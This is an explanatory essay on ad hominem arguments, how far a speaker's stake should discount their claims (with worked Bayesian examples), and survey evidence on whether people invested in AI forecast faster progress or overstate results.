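An *ad hominem* is an attack on the person who makes an argument, and textbooks commonly list it as a fallacy. Palomar College's *Ad Hominem*, a teaching page, gives the example of someone who dismisses a case for a larger military budget because the person making it works in a munitions factory. But its author adds that people in law, journalism, politics and business are right to watch for conflicts of interest. Judges, for example, have to step aside from cases that could affect their own interests.

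The college calls this kind of attack "circumstantial". The philosophers of argument Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, use that word only for a charge of inconsistency, as when a journalist reminds a politician who favours war that he used to be a conscientious objector. They call an attack on someone's interests the "bias" type, as when the journalist points out that the politician has just bought a large holding in an arms company. They find it odd that the journalist complains in the first case that the politician's opinion clashes with his life, and in the second that it fits his life too well.

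Critics can also attack a speaker for having nothing at stake. In another of their cases, a retired Dutch general tells his family that the government should send ground forces to the Gulf, and his grandson retorts that grandpa won't have to go. An executive who forecasts mass unemployment may be told both that he profits from the forecast and that his own job is safe.

Krabbe and Walton give the example of Wilma, a director of an American coal company who argues that reports of acid rain are greatly exaggerated. Bob points out her directorship and says that nobody should take her argument at face value. Krabbe and Walton think Bob's point is useful, particularly if Wilma had not disclosed her position. But if she had called acid rain a serious problem, Bob could have asked why she worked for a company that caused it. They call this the Houtlosser dilemma. The head of an AI company faces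 a similar one. If she says that powerful AI is close, people say she is trying to attract investors. If she says it is far off, they say she is trying to avoid regulation. If she says it is dangerous, they ask why she is building it.

Their solution is that Bob's remark shifts the burden of argument to Wilma, who can then meet it. She could concede that people would expect a coal director to say this, and cite an independent agency's investigation that reached the same result. They warn that listeners easily give an attack like Bob's too much weight and treat it as decisive. The harshest form of the attack, which logicians call poisoning the well, leaves the other person with no possible reply, as when the journalist tells the politician that no member of his party can ever judge the matter objectively.

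Walton (2000) argues in *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem* that an argument is fallacious when someone uses it in a way that blocks the purpose of the discussion. The same remark about a consultant's shareholdings can therefore be fair when a ministry is deciding whether to hire him, but a diversion when it is checking his arithmetic. Walton also requires the facts about the person to be relevant to the conclusion. In an example from Scientific American, reminding people that Tom Cruise is a Scientologist may put them off his film, but his religion has no bearing on whether he can act.

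People don't always follow such rules even when they know them. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, especially unconscious ones, can make an irrelevant attack seem effective even to listeners who recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone who has seen a researcher called a "grifter" may keep discounting her results after learning that the charge was baseless.

### Where a belief comes from

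The genetic fallacy is the broader mistake of judging a belief by its origin alone. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring structure of benzene when he dreamed of a snake seizing its own tail. The dream was no reason to accept or reject the structure, which chemists could test by experiment. If Kekulé had offered only the dream, his colleagues would have been right to ignore him. The origin of a claim matters most when the listener has little other evidence.

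Relying on testimony means taking someone's word for something, and philosophers disagree about what entitles us to do it. David Hume held that we trust people because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid held that we may trust them by default until we find a reason for doubt. A speaker's stake in a claim matters on either view, because experience also teaches us that people with a stake can be less reliable, and that is a reason for doubt.

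But doubt about a speaker is different from evidence against the claim. The American philosopher John Pollock explained the difference with an object that looks red. If a friend who knows the object says it is white, you have a reason to think it isn't red. If you notice a red lamp shining on it, you lose your reason for thinking it is red, but it may still be red, since a red object would look that way too. Similarly, learning that a speaker has a stake in a claim undercuts their word as a reason to believe it, but doesn't give you a reason to think it is false.

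Courts treat witnesses in roughly this way. *Instrumental Ad Hominem Attacks Under the Maryland Rules of Evidence* explains that a lawyer in Maryland may show that a witness has a bias or an interest in the outcome that may affect the testimony. The jury can then give the testimony less weight without assuming that the opposite happened.

### An illustration with numbers

How much to discount a claim depends on how often the speaker would make it if it were false. In an invented example, suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI system can do a bookkeeper's job. A careful speaker, who still makes some mistakes, would make that claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. For a promoter, the figures would be 95% and 85%.

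Suppose 30 of 100 such systems can do the job and 70 can't. The careful speaker will praise 24 of the good ones and 14 of the bad ones, so 63% of the 38 systems he praises can do the job. The promoter will praise, on average, 28.5 of the good ones and 59.5 of the bad ones, so only 32% of the systems he praises can do the job.

| Who makes the claim | Chance of making it if true | Chance of making it if false | Listener's new estimate |
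|---|---|---|---|
| Careful speaker | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Promoter | 95% | 85% | 32% |
| Could be either, with even chances | 87.5% | 52.5% | 42% |

The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. If *p* is the listener's starting estimate, *t* the chance that the speaker makes the claim if it is true, and *f* the chance that he makes it if it is false, the new estimate is (*p* × *t*) / (*p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f*). For a given *p*, the new estimate depends only on the ratio of *t* to *f*. That ratio is 4 for the careful speaker and about 1.1 for the promoter, whose praise is weak evidence because he would probably have given it even if it were undeserved.

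Mandy Rice-Davies made the same point in a London court in 1963. When a barrister told her that Lord Astor denied having slept with her, she replied, "He would, wouldn't he?" Astor had a reason to deny it whether or not it had happened, so his denial was only weak evidence for his account, but it wasn't evidence against it.

A listener who can't tell which speaker he is hearing ends up 42% confident in the claim, below the midpoint between 63% and 32%, because the promoter makes such claims more than twice as often. Hearing the claim therefore raises the chance that the speaker is a promoter from 50% to about 70%.

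The estimate falls below 30% only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. Some people behave this way, such as a shopkeeper who gives the most praise to goods that won't sell on their merits. If he would praise a product 60% of the time when it is good and 80% of the time when it is bad, his praise should lower the listener's estimate from 30% to 24%. A critic who wants to use a company's enthusiasm as evidence against its product has to show that the company is more likely to praise a bad product than a good one. The critic can't show this just by pointing to the company's profits.

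The promoter's silence would be more informative than his praise. He keeps quiet about 5% of the good systems and 15% of the bad ones, so if he had the chance to speak and said nothing, the listener should lower the probability that the system is good from 30% to 12.5%. Praise from ten such promoters, each judging independently, would raise it to 57%, which is less than praise from one careful speaker would. In practice, promoters in the same industry read the same announcements and hope for the same investors, so praise from ten of them would raise it by less.

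Nobody knows these rates for a real researcher, but a listener can look for signs of them. If someone has called every new system a breakthrough for ten years, *f* is high. If she has also publicly called some of her own company's products disappointing, *f* is probably lower.

### Evidence the listener can inspect

Suppose the promoter also publishes a test that anyone can rerun. A system that can do the job has a 90% chance of passing, and one that can't has a 10% chance. If a listener ignores the promoter's praise and starts out 30% confident that the system can do the job, a pass raises that confidence to 79%. Who owns shares in the company doesn't affect this calculation.

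The promoter's motive still matters because he chose which test to publish. Suppose he ran ten separate tests of this kind and published only one, which the system passed. A system that can't do the job has a 65% chance of passing at least one by luck, so the published pass raises the listener's estimate only to about 40%. Even a listener who can see that the test is genuine can therefore overestimate how much it proves. The promoter's stake is a good reason to ask how many other tests he ran.

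Sometimes outsiders can see neither the tests nor the reasons, as with the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. A company may have a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders then have to rely on testimony, and the company's stake in the claim matters in full.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

Jessica Taylor, who had worked on AI safety, made perhaps the strongest case for suspicion in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that several pressures distort discussion in favour of "short timelines", meaning forecasts that AGI is close. Forecasts of early success help attract money. Some people who expected AGI soon would not give their reasons in public, because they feared that explaining how AGI might be built would help someone build it. Taylor also saw a habit of discouraging public criticism in researchers' Twitter replies to the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had criticised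 deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI.

Her strongest argument is about secrecy. If researchers say that AGI is near but can't say why, nobody else can check their reasoning or tell their forecast from an invented date. One reader suggested a partial remedy: researchers could publish the probabilities they give to different dates, say roughly how much of their view rests on things they won't disclose, and explain the rest. If a forecast rests 70% on published trends and 30% on secrets, outsiders can still examine much of the reasoning.

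Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, agreed with Taylor that businesses were probably too optimistic, for about the same reasons. But most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits, and he saw no reason to hold businessmen's folly against them. He also thought that someone could write an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. If so, Taylor's list of pressures shouldn't change anybody's mind, because a writer could have compiled it whether or not AGI was coming soon.

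One reader replied to Alexander that nonprofits and universities have even more incentive than businesses to call a technology extremely dangerous, because people seek their advice when they see great opportunities and great risks. Another reader described a motive to predict slower progress, saying that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, many of whom feared that the field would lose credibility and funding if a bubble burst and thought a distant date looked scientifically respectable.

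Taylor replied that she didn't think she could have written an equally compelling essay for the other side, even if she had told plausible lies. She said courts manage to decide which case is stronger even though a lawyer can argue for anything. That is partly fair, but a court hears both sides before it decides, and her essay argued only one. Alexander had a better suggestion, which was to ask AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying. Their answers would give some idea of how strong each pressure was.

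They also disagreed about the word "scam". Taylor thought a scheme could deceive people whatever its organisers consciously believed. Alexander, in a separate post, "Against Lie Inflation", wanted to keep "lie" for statements the speaker knows to be false. He argued that if the word also covers unconscious bias, people will use it against opponents and excuse the same failing in friends. Another blogger generally disliked the broader usage too, but objected to Alexander's reasoning. This blogger argued that biased reasoning, unlike a simple mistake, responds to incentives, including the prospect of blame, so people shouldn't excuse it as an ordinary human failing.

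Someone in that discussion suggested a way to tell lying from self-deception. Suppose a man who is running late says he will arrive in ten minutes, and it takes him twenty. He was lying if he would have said "twenty" to a friend when nothing depended on the answer, but he had fooled himself if he would still have said "ten". The same test works for a researcher whose private forecasts become known, because they can be compared with the public ones.

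Taylor said in the essay that she would have written a substantially different post, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for early AGI had merit. Her suspicion therefore depended partly on a technical judgement, and readers who disagreed with her needed to hear the case for that judgement more than they needed to hear about anyone's funding. In the 1940s C. S. Lewis coined the term Bulverism for assuming that someone is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, who heard his father correctly argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. Her reply gave no evidence about whether the argument was right.

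Most people can't assess technical arguments about AI, and nobody has time to check everything, so it is reasonable to consider motives when deciding whose claims to check first. But considering motives is no substitute for checking. Six years after the essay appeared, someone who had discussed it in 2019 admitted having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical and economic impact, and now thought the "AI boosters" had been "directionally correct" whatever their incentives. This is one person's hindsight, and it concerns AI's usefulness more than the date of AGI, on which the optimists may still have been wrong. But anyone in 2019 who treated the boosters' incentives as evidence that AI would disappoint would have been misled.

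### What the accusers stand to gain

People who accuse AI researchers of hype have stakes too. A company that has fallen behind gains if customers think the leader's results are inflated. A company that releases open models, which anyone can download and run, may lose business if governments restrict them, so it gains if people dismiss warnings of danger as hype. A writer known for scepticism about AI may lose paying subscribers and conference invitations if he changes his mind.

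Academics compete for attention and credit. In one exchange that Taylor discussed, Marcus quoted the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying that deep learning needed to be extended to do things like reasoning, and added that he himself had been saying much the same since 2012. Some researchers thought he was trying to claim priority. Marcus may well have wanted the credit, but that doesn't affect whether deep learning needed extending or whether he had said so first.

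Those who accuse AI companies of recklessness can benefit as well. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, pointed out in 2026 that people who speak out against the companies can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. Its author thought this worth taking into account but said that it didn't invalidate the warnings. (The same issue carried a sponsor's item on AI in customer service and a plug for the author's own book, which don't invalidate his opinion either.)

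The same arithmetic applies to accusers. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a claim is hype, and a professional sceptic would call it hype 95% of the time if it is and 85% of the time if it isn't. If the sceptic calls it hype, the listener should raise that estimate to 32%. If the sceptic shows that the company ran ten tests and published one, the listener can check that, and the sceptic's motive to exaggerate, such as speaking fees, no longer matters.

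Even when enthusiasts and sceptics have opposing stakes, the truth does not necessarily lie halfway between their claims. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an online essay that criticises the forecasting models behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, gives the example of a city council considering a railway. The politicians who want it typically produce an optimistic forecast and their opponents a pessimistic one, by adjusting assumptions such as how many drivers will switch to the train. Suppose that 10,000 passengers a day is a sensible estimate, and that the supporters say 20,000 and the opponents 8,000. The halfway figure is 14,000, so splitting the difference rewards the side that exaggerated more. A resident would do better to compare each side's assumption about drivers with how many people gave up their cars when a similar town built a line.

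## Do people who stand to gain from AI predict faster progress?

To decide how much to discount a forecast from someone who stands to gain from AI, a listener needs a rough idea of how much such a stake usually shifts forecasts. Researchers have tried to estimate this by comparing the forecasts of people who gain from AI with those of people who gain less or nothing. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a gap between the groups can have several causes, some of which don't involve dishonesty.

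### How a stake could raise a forecast

People who stand to gain from AI may simply overstate its pace on purpose. For example, the founder of an AI company might think AGI will probably arrive around 2045 but tell investors 2032. Motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether one likes its conclusion, can lead to the same forecast without any lying. An engineer with shares in the company might accept encouraging test results at once but look for faults in discouraging ones, and after a few years sincerely believe that AGI will arrive in 2032.

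Competition for money can also push a whole field toward shorter forecasts. If two laboratories want the same grant, and one promises results in ten years while the other says thirty, the sponsor will be tempted to fund the first. The more cautious laboratory then either gives a shorter estimate next time or has to shrink for lack of funding.

Who joins the field can also slant its forecasts, even if everyone reports their views honestly and nobody changes their mind. Statisticians call this a selection effect. Suppose that half of 100 computer science students expect AGI in 20 years and half expect it in 60. AI research looks more urgent to those who expect AGI sooner, so 80% of them enter the field, compared with 20% of the others. The field gains 40 people who expect AGI in 20 years and 10 who expect it in 60. These new researchers' average forecast is 28 years, while the average for all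 100 students was 40.

Hiring can widen the imbalance. If 40 researchers expect AGI in 20 years and 10 expect it in 60, a company that aims to build AGI and hires 30% of the first group and 10% of the second ends up with twelve people who hold the short view and one who holds the long one. Journalists may then widen it further, because "AGI by 2030" makes a better headline than "I don't know, perhaps late this century". As a result, the public hears mostly from the people with the shortest timelines in a group that already leaned toward short ones.

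Comparing private forecasts with public ones can expose deliberate overstatement, but it can't distinguish motivated reasoning from selection. Motivated reasoning should lead a person to predict earlier dates for AI milestones after she acquires a financial stake in an AI company, whereas under pure selection she held the same view before she applied to work there. A survey that asks each person only once can't separate the two explanations, because it doesn't show whether her forecast changed.

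### Promises that attract money

Some sociologists of technology study the effects of promises as well as whether they are true. In 1993 Harro van Lente described a cycle that begins when researchers promise that a technology will be possible. Sponsors and firms put it on their agendas and fund work on it. The promise then becomes a requirement, because the researchers have to show their funders progress, and rival firms join in for fear of being left behind. Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and van Lente reviewed this line of work, known as the sociology of expectations, in 2006. They called expectations "performative", meaning that they help to bring about the future they describe. A common example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers planned their investment to keep up with it, which helped to keep it true.

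The chance that a project succeeds can depend on whether it gets funded, which complicates the charge of hype. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of success within ten years without new money and a 30% chance with it. The 30% figure is far too high if the sponsor doesn't pay, so a researcher who quotes it to him is being honest only if she makes the condition clear. Funding doesn't guarantee quick success either. Sponsors paid for a good deal of AI research after Simon's address in 1957, and it still took forty years for a computer to beat the world chess champion.

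### Who is most certain?

For *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a book on nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie interviewed people involved and found that confidence in the missiles' accuracy was highest among those who backed the missiles but did not produce the evidence themselves. Those closest to the testing knew how untidy the evidence was and had doubts. People committed to a rival weapon, such as the bomber, had even more doubts. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technical work, the most confident group sits in a dip, which MacKenzie called the "certainty trough".

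If AI resembles missile guidance, the boldest forecasts should come from investors, sales staff and perhaps chief executives, rather than from the researchers who train and test the systems. MacKenzie sketched his curve rather than deriving it from measurements, and some heads of AI companies were researchers themselves. Still, the curve gives a reason not to treat everyone with a stake in AI as one group, since an engineer may own as many shares as an executive but see the system fail much more often.

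The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think the researchers are overconfident. In their 2022 essay *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?*, they grant that any field has self-serving reasons to hype itself, but say that many deep learning researchers believe their own predictions. They attribute this overconfidence to the field's habits and history. Its core belief is that the same general methods will solve a new problem if given enough training examples, so success at recognising images makes success at other tasks look close. Much of the field's experience comes from advertising and product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, so researchers have had little practice in turning a good laboratory score into a safe self-driving car. They also remember proving wrong the sceptics who dismissed neural networks, the technique behind deep learning,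 for decades, and so they tend to dismiss new sceptics.

That memory probably reflects selection too. The people who kept working on neural networks when they were unpopular were likely the ones who believed in them most, and ignoring criticism worked out well for them.

Narayanan and Kapoor had a book on the subject to promote, so they had a stake too. Their essay also assumes that researchers are overconfident and tries to explain why. A reader who thought the researchers' forecasts were about right could accept everything it says about grudges and habits without concluding that anyone was biased. Testing whether people with a stake predict faster progress requires collecting forecasts and comparing them.

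### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was an early attempt to answer this question. It used 257 predictions about AI, made from 1950 onwards, which researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, had gathered from the literature. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50% chance. Experts' dates often differed by fifty years.

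Armstrong and Sotala used these dates to test the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death, so their supposed stake is survival rather than money. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen that close by chance, so the excess is slight.

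The result rules out a narrow version of the idea, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their lives. But someone who hopes to be saved by AI has no reason to prefer the last possible moment to an earlier date. A better test would compare older and younger people with the same knowledge. If hopes of survival drive forecasts, the older people should expect a shorter wait.

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old saying that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that such a date makes a researcher's work look important but falls too late to embarrass him during his career. This doesn't explain why non-experts such as journalists, who have no research career to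 protect, made similar predictions.

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody could tell expert predictions from non-expert ones. That would suggest that a career in AI, with the stake that comes with it, makes little difference to the date a person predicts. But *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), an online review that the research group AI Impacts last updated in 2020, reported that errors in the analysis had put the finding in doubt. The sample was also self-selected, since it consisted of predictions that people had chosen to publish. Armstrong and Sotala cite Brad Darrach's article in *Life* as an example of a claim that AI was imminent, but Darrach misquoted the researchers, so the article is better evidence of his views than of theirs.

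AI Impacts also estimated how much two biases bring forecasts forward. It estimated that voluntary public statements give dates less than a decade earlier than survey answers do, and that asking groups selected for optimism brings forecasts forward by around two decades. Both figures are guesses. If they are roughly right, selection alone would explain a finding that AI researchers expect AGI twenty years sooner than other scientists, so the gap would not by itself support an accusation of hype.

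### A panel of 339 experts

A survey reduces the bias towards people who like making announcements, because the organisers choose whom to ask. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey due to run for three years. Its 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

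If having a stake in AI leads people to predict faster progress, the industry group should predict the fastest. After three rounds of questions, the institute found no systematic difference between the expert groups. It compared each pair of groups on every question where one answer clearly meant faster progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The extra dozen or so are hard to interpret because the comparisons overlap.

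Forecasts varied far more between individual experts than between groups. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. (Narayanan is one of the paper's many co-authors.) We can therefore infer very little about a panellist's forecast from the fact that she works in industry.

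The panel is an imperfect test, though, of whether having a stake in AI affects people's forecasts. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and an employee elsewhere may gain much less if people believe that AGI is close. The other experts have stakes too, since a policy researcher who specialises in AI becomes more important if AI does. The groups may agree because stakes have little effect, or because they all took up the subject believing that AI was important.

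Superforecasters make a better comparison, since they qualified through their accuracy on other subjects. Their forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the experts' in 69% of cases, while they predicted slower progress in 26% and faster progress in 4%. The median expert expected driverless cars to make 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. A stake in AI or selection would lead experts to predict faster progress, but better knowledge of the technology might too. The gap was reversed on one question, where superforecasters expected drugs discovered by AI to make up 45% of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 and the experts expected 25%.

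Company leaders' forecasts differed from the experts' much more than the expert groups' forecasts differed from one another. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. When somebody wrote in August 2025 that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Elon Musk, who led the AI company xAI, replied that the estimates were "about right". The median expert, by contrast, expected US white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, less than the 6.8% implied by past trends.

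The leaders' predictions vary, however. That same month Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI might come within five to ten years, possibly at the lower end. Neither his range nor Amodei's "could" is a median forecast. The panellists all answered the same written questions, whereas the leaders' figures come from remarks on various occasions, and people tend to quote the striking ones.

### What the scenario question asked

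The institute also compared the leaders with the panel on AI progress in general, using scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels, outdo any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. The institute at first mistakenly reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that the question had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030.

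The blogger titotal showed with worked examples in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the difference changes the answer. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect on average is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 28%. The organisers score forecasts by the square of the error, so her best answer is 28% rather than 23%. If they used the absolute error, her best answer would be 10%, the share she thinks most likely.

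Few people do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, and titotal suspected that many respondents had instead given their own probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster admitted misreading it.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the form of the question, saying that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that the panel's vote gives the organisers something to score forecasts against. They also said the mistake didn't much affect their main findings, which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the mistake didn't invalidate the rest of the report, but pointed out that only a few of the 18 questions dealt with AI progress in broad terms.

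Under the new wording, people with different expectations about AI can give the same answer. An engineer who is sure of rapid progress but expects half the panel to deny it would answer 50%, and so would an economist who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel to recognise it. The question could therefore hide a real difference between industry and everyone else, although the overall comparison doesn't depend on this question alone.

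Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less had no lower option, and reading the three descriptions may have raised their idea of ordinary progress. Such an effect would make the whole panel look more optimistic without necessarily changing the gaps between groups.

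### Company staff, economists and the public

A later survey by some of the same researchers separated the speed of AI progress from its effect on the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, analysed answers from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy, both overall and assuming each scenario came true. Most of the published results combine the company staff and the policy researchers as "AI experts". This makes it harder to tell whether having a stake in AI affects forecasts, because the group mixes people who build AI for a living with people who study how to govern it.

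The groups differed little on the speed of AI progress. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14.0% chance, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 5% to 20%, and the middle half of the economists' from 7% to 20%. The public's average was higher than the economists', though most members of the public gain nothing from predicting rapid progress.

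The table shows each group's median forecasts for economic growth and for labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. That share was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Yearly growth to 2030 | Yearly growth to 2050 | Yearly growth to 2050 if AI progress is rapid | Labour force in 2050 | Labour force in 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
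| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

(Each growth figure is an average over the five years before the date.)

The AI experts and the economists differ most on growth when both assume rapid AI progress and look ahead to 2050. The AI experts expect growth of 5.3% a year, which would double the economy in about 13 years, while the economists expect 3.5%, which would take about 20. But they are disagreeing about how very capable AI would affect an economy, and economists have more training in that than engineers.

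The AI experts were more pessimistic than the economists about some effects of AI. Assuming rapid progress, they expected 8% unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6%, and a median household income of $95,000, compared with $100,000. Predicting lower household incomes is an odd way to promote AI, though a gloomy forecast can also promote a product by making it seem powerful.

Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how fast AI would progress. Some of that 16% may reflect different ideas of what "rapid" means. Even so, economists who disagree about AI and growth are mostly disagreeing about economics. A company head who predicts mass unemployment is also making an economic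 claim, and knowing what his next model can do helps him with only part of it.

The industry sample is the weakest part of the survey. The organisers sent about 2,200 invitations to company staff, counting duplicates, and 30 people finished. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Engineers who believed AGI was two years away might well have been too busy trying to build it to take part. Karger and colleagues say that the results for the smaller groups describe the participants rather than their professions, and that the survey may have missed the industry's most extreme views. They also wonder whether showing participants charts of past growth kept everyone's forecasts close to historical trends. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Muehlhauser reviewed early AI forecasts, funded the survey. It was worried about advanced AI, so it would presumably have found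 bolder forecasts more useful.

### Why company leaders stand apart

In surveys, people who work in the AI industry give forecasts much like everyone else's. Several of the people who run the industry give different forecasts, and the surveys don't show why.

The leaders may be exaggerating, since a chief executive speaks in public and has investors to impress. An engineer's answer is reported only as part of a group median, so she gains nothing by inflating it. For the same reason, her answer doesn't show what she would say if she were speaking publicly for the company.

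Leaders may also know more, since they see results that their companies haven't published. But the engineers who produced those results have seen them too, so they should be about as optimistic. The institute could help test this by comparing LEAP's 20 respondents from leading companies with the rest, though 20 people across five companies is a small sample.

Selection alone could explain the gap. Someone who thinks AGI is sixty years away is unlikely to found a company to build it, and would struggle to raise billions of dollars. If one researcher in a hundred expects AGI within three years, the founders will probably come from that one per cent. Comparing them with the field will then show a large gap, whether or not owning shares affects anyone's judgement. MacKenzie's trough would also predict a gap, because a chief executive is committed to the technology but seldom runs the tests. None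 of this shows whose forecasts are more accurate, since a group with no stake in AI can still be wrong.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by following the same people over time. LEAP questions its panellists repeatedly, and over three years some of them will change jobs. If an academic already expected AGI by 2030 before she joined OpenAI, she didn't get that belief from the job. If she starts to expect AGI five years sooner shortly after joining, either her shares or what she has learned there could be responsible. People who leave would help researchers distinguish these two causes. An engineer who resigns and sells his shares still remembers what he saw, so if he then expects AGI later, the shares had probably partly influenced his forecast, unless he resigned because he had already lost faith in the project.

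## How often are existing AI results overstated?

Readers can check a claim about an existing result against the result itself, but nobody can yet say whether the company leaders' forecasts are right.

Overstated claims are rarely false outright but often stronger than the evidence warrants, according to *RIGOURATE* (2026), a paper on software that checks researchers' abstracts against the evidence in the rest of their papers. Suppose a company's program correctly answers 90 of 100 questions from a law exam. A spokesman who says it answered 95 has made a false statement. If he says 90 but doesn't mention that 60 of the questions were in the program's training data, he has left out a qualification. If he discloses everything and a newspaper reader still concludes that the program can practise law, the reader has made the mistake, though the spokesman shares the blame if he foresaw it and did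 nothing.

### Press releases and the scientists who approve them

Some of the best counts come from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and 668 related news stories. It graded the strength of the claims in each text and counted a release or news story as exaggerated if its claims were stronger than the article's. For example, an article might say that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, while the press release says that it "might increase" the risk and the newspaper says that it "increases" the risk.

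| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it when the release did | News stories containing it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' press releases. Journalists may have copied it, but the study was observational, so something in the research papers may instead have led both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. Scientists usually help draft and approve these releases. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number told Sumner and colleagues that their own releases had gone further than the science justified.

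The exaggeration brought the universities little extra coverage. At least one news story followed 59% of the releases with exaggerated advice and 52% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was also about seven points for the other two kinds of exaggeration, so exaggerating may still have helped slightly.

The comparison treats the journal article as the standard, so it misses any exaggeration in the article itself and counts a press officer's plain account of an overcautious paper as exaggeration. Sumner and colleagues think the missed exaggeration is the larger problem, since pressure to publish already pushes scientists to claim as much as they can.

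The same group later examined press releases from journals and found less exaggeration. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* reported that 23% had inflated advice and 21% had inflated causal claims. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found that exaggerated causal claims became less common after the original study. The timing doesn't prove that the study caused the decline, but it suggests that the habit of exaggerating can change.

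### Doctors against machines

Exaggeration can also begin in the research paper. *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning programs with doctors at reading medical images. In 61 of them, the researchers stated in the abstract that the program did at least as well as the doctors. Only nine studies were prospective, meaning that the test was planned before the cases were collected, and only six took place in a working clinic. Half of the studies used four or fewer experts for comparison. The reviewers judged 58 of the 81 to be at high risk of bias.

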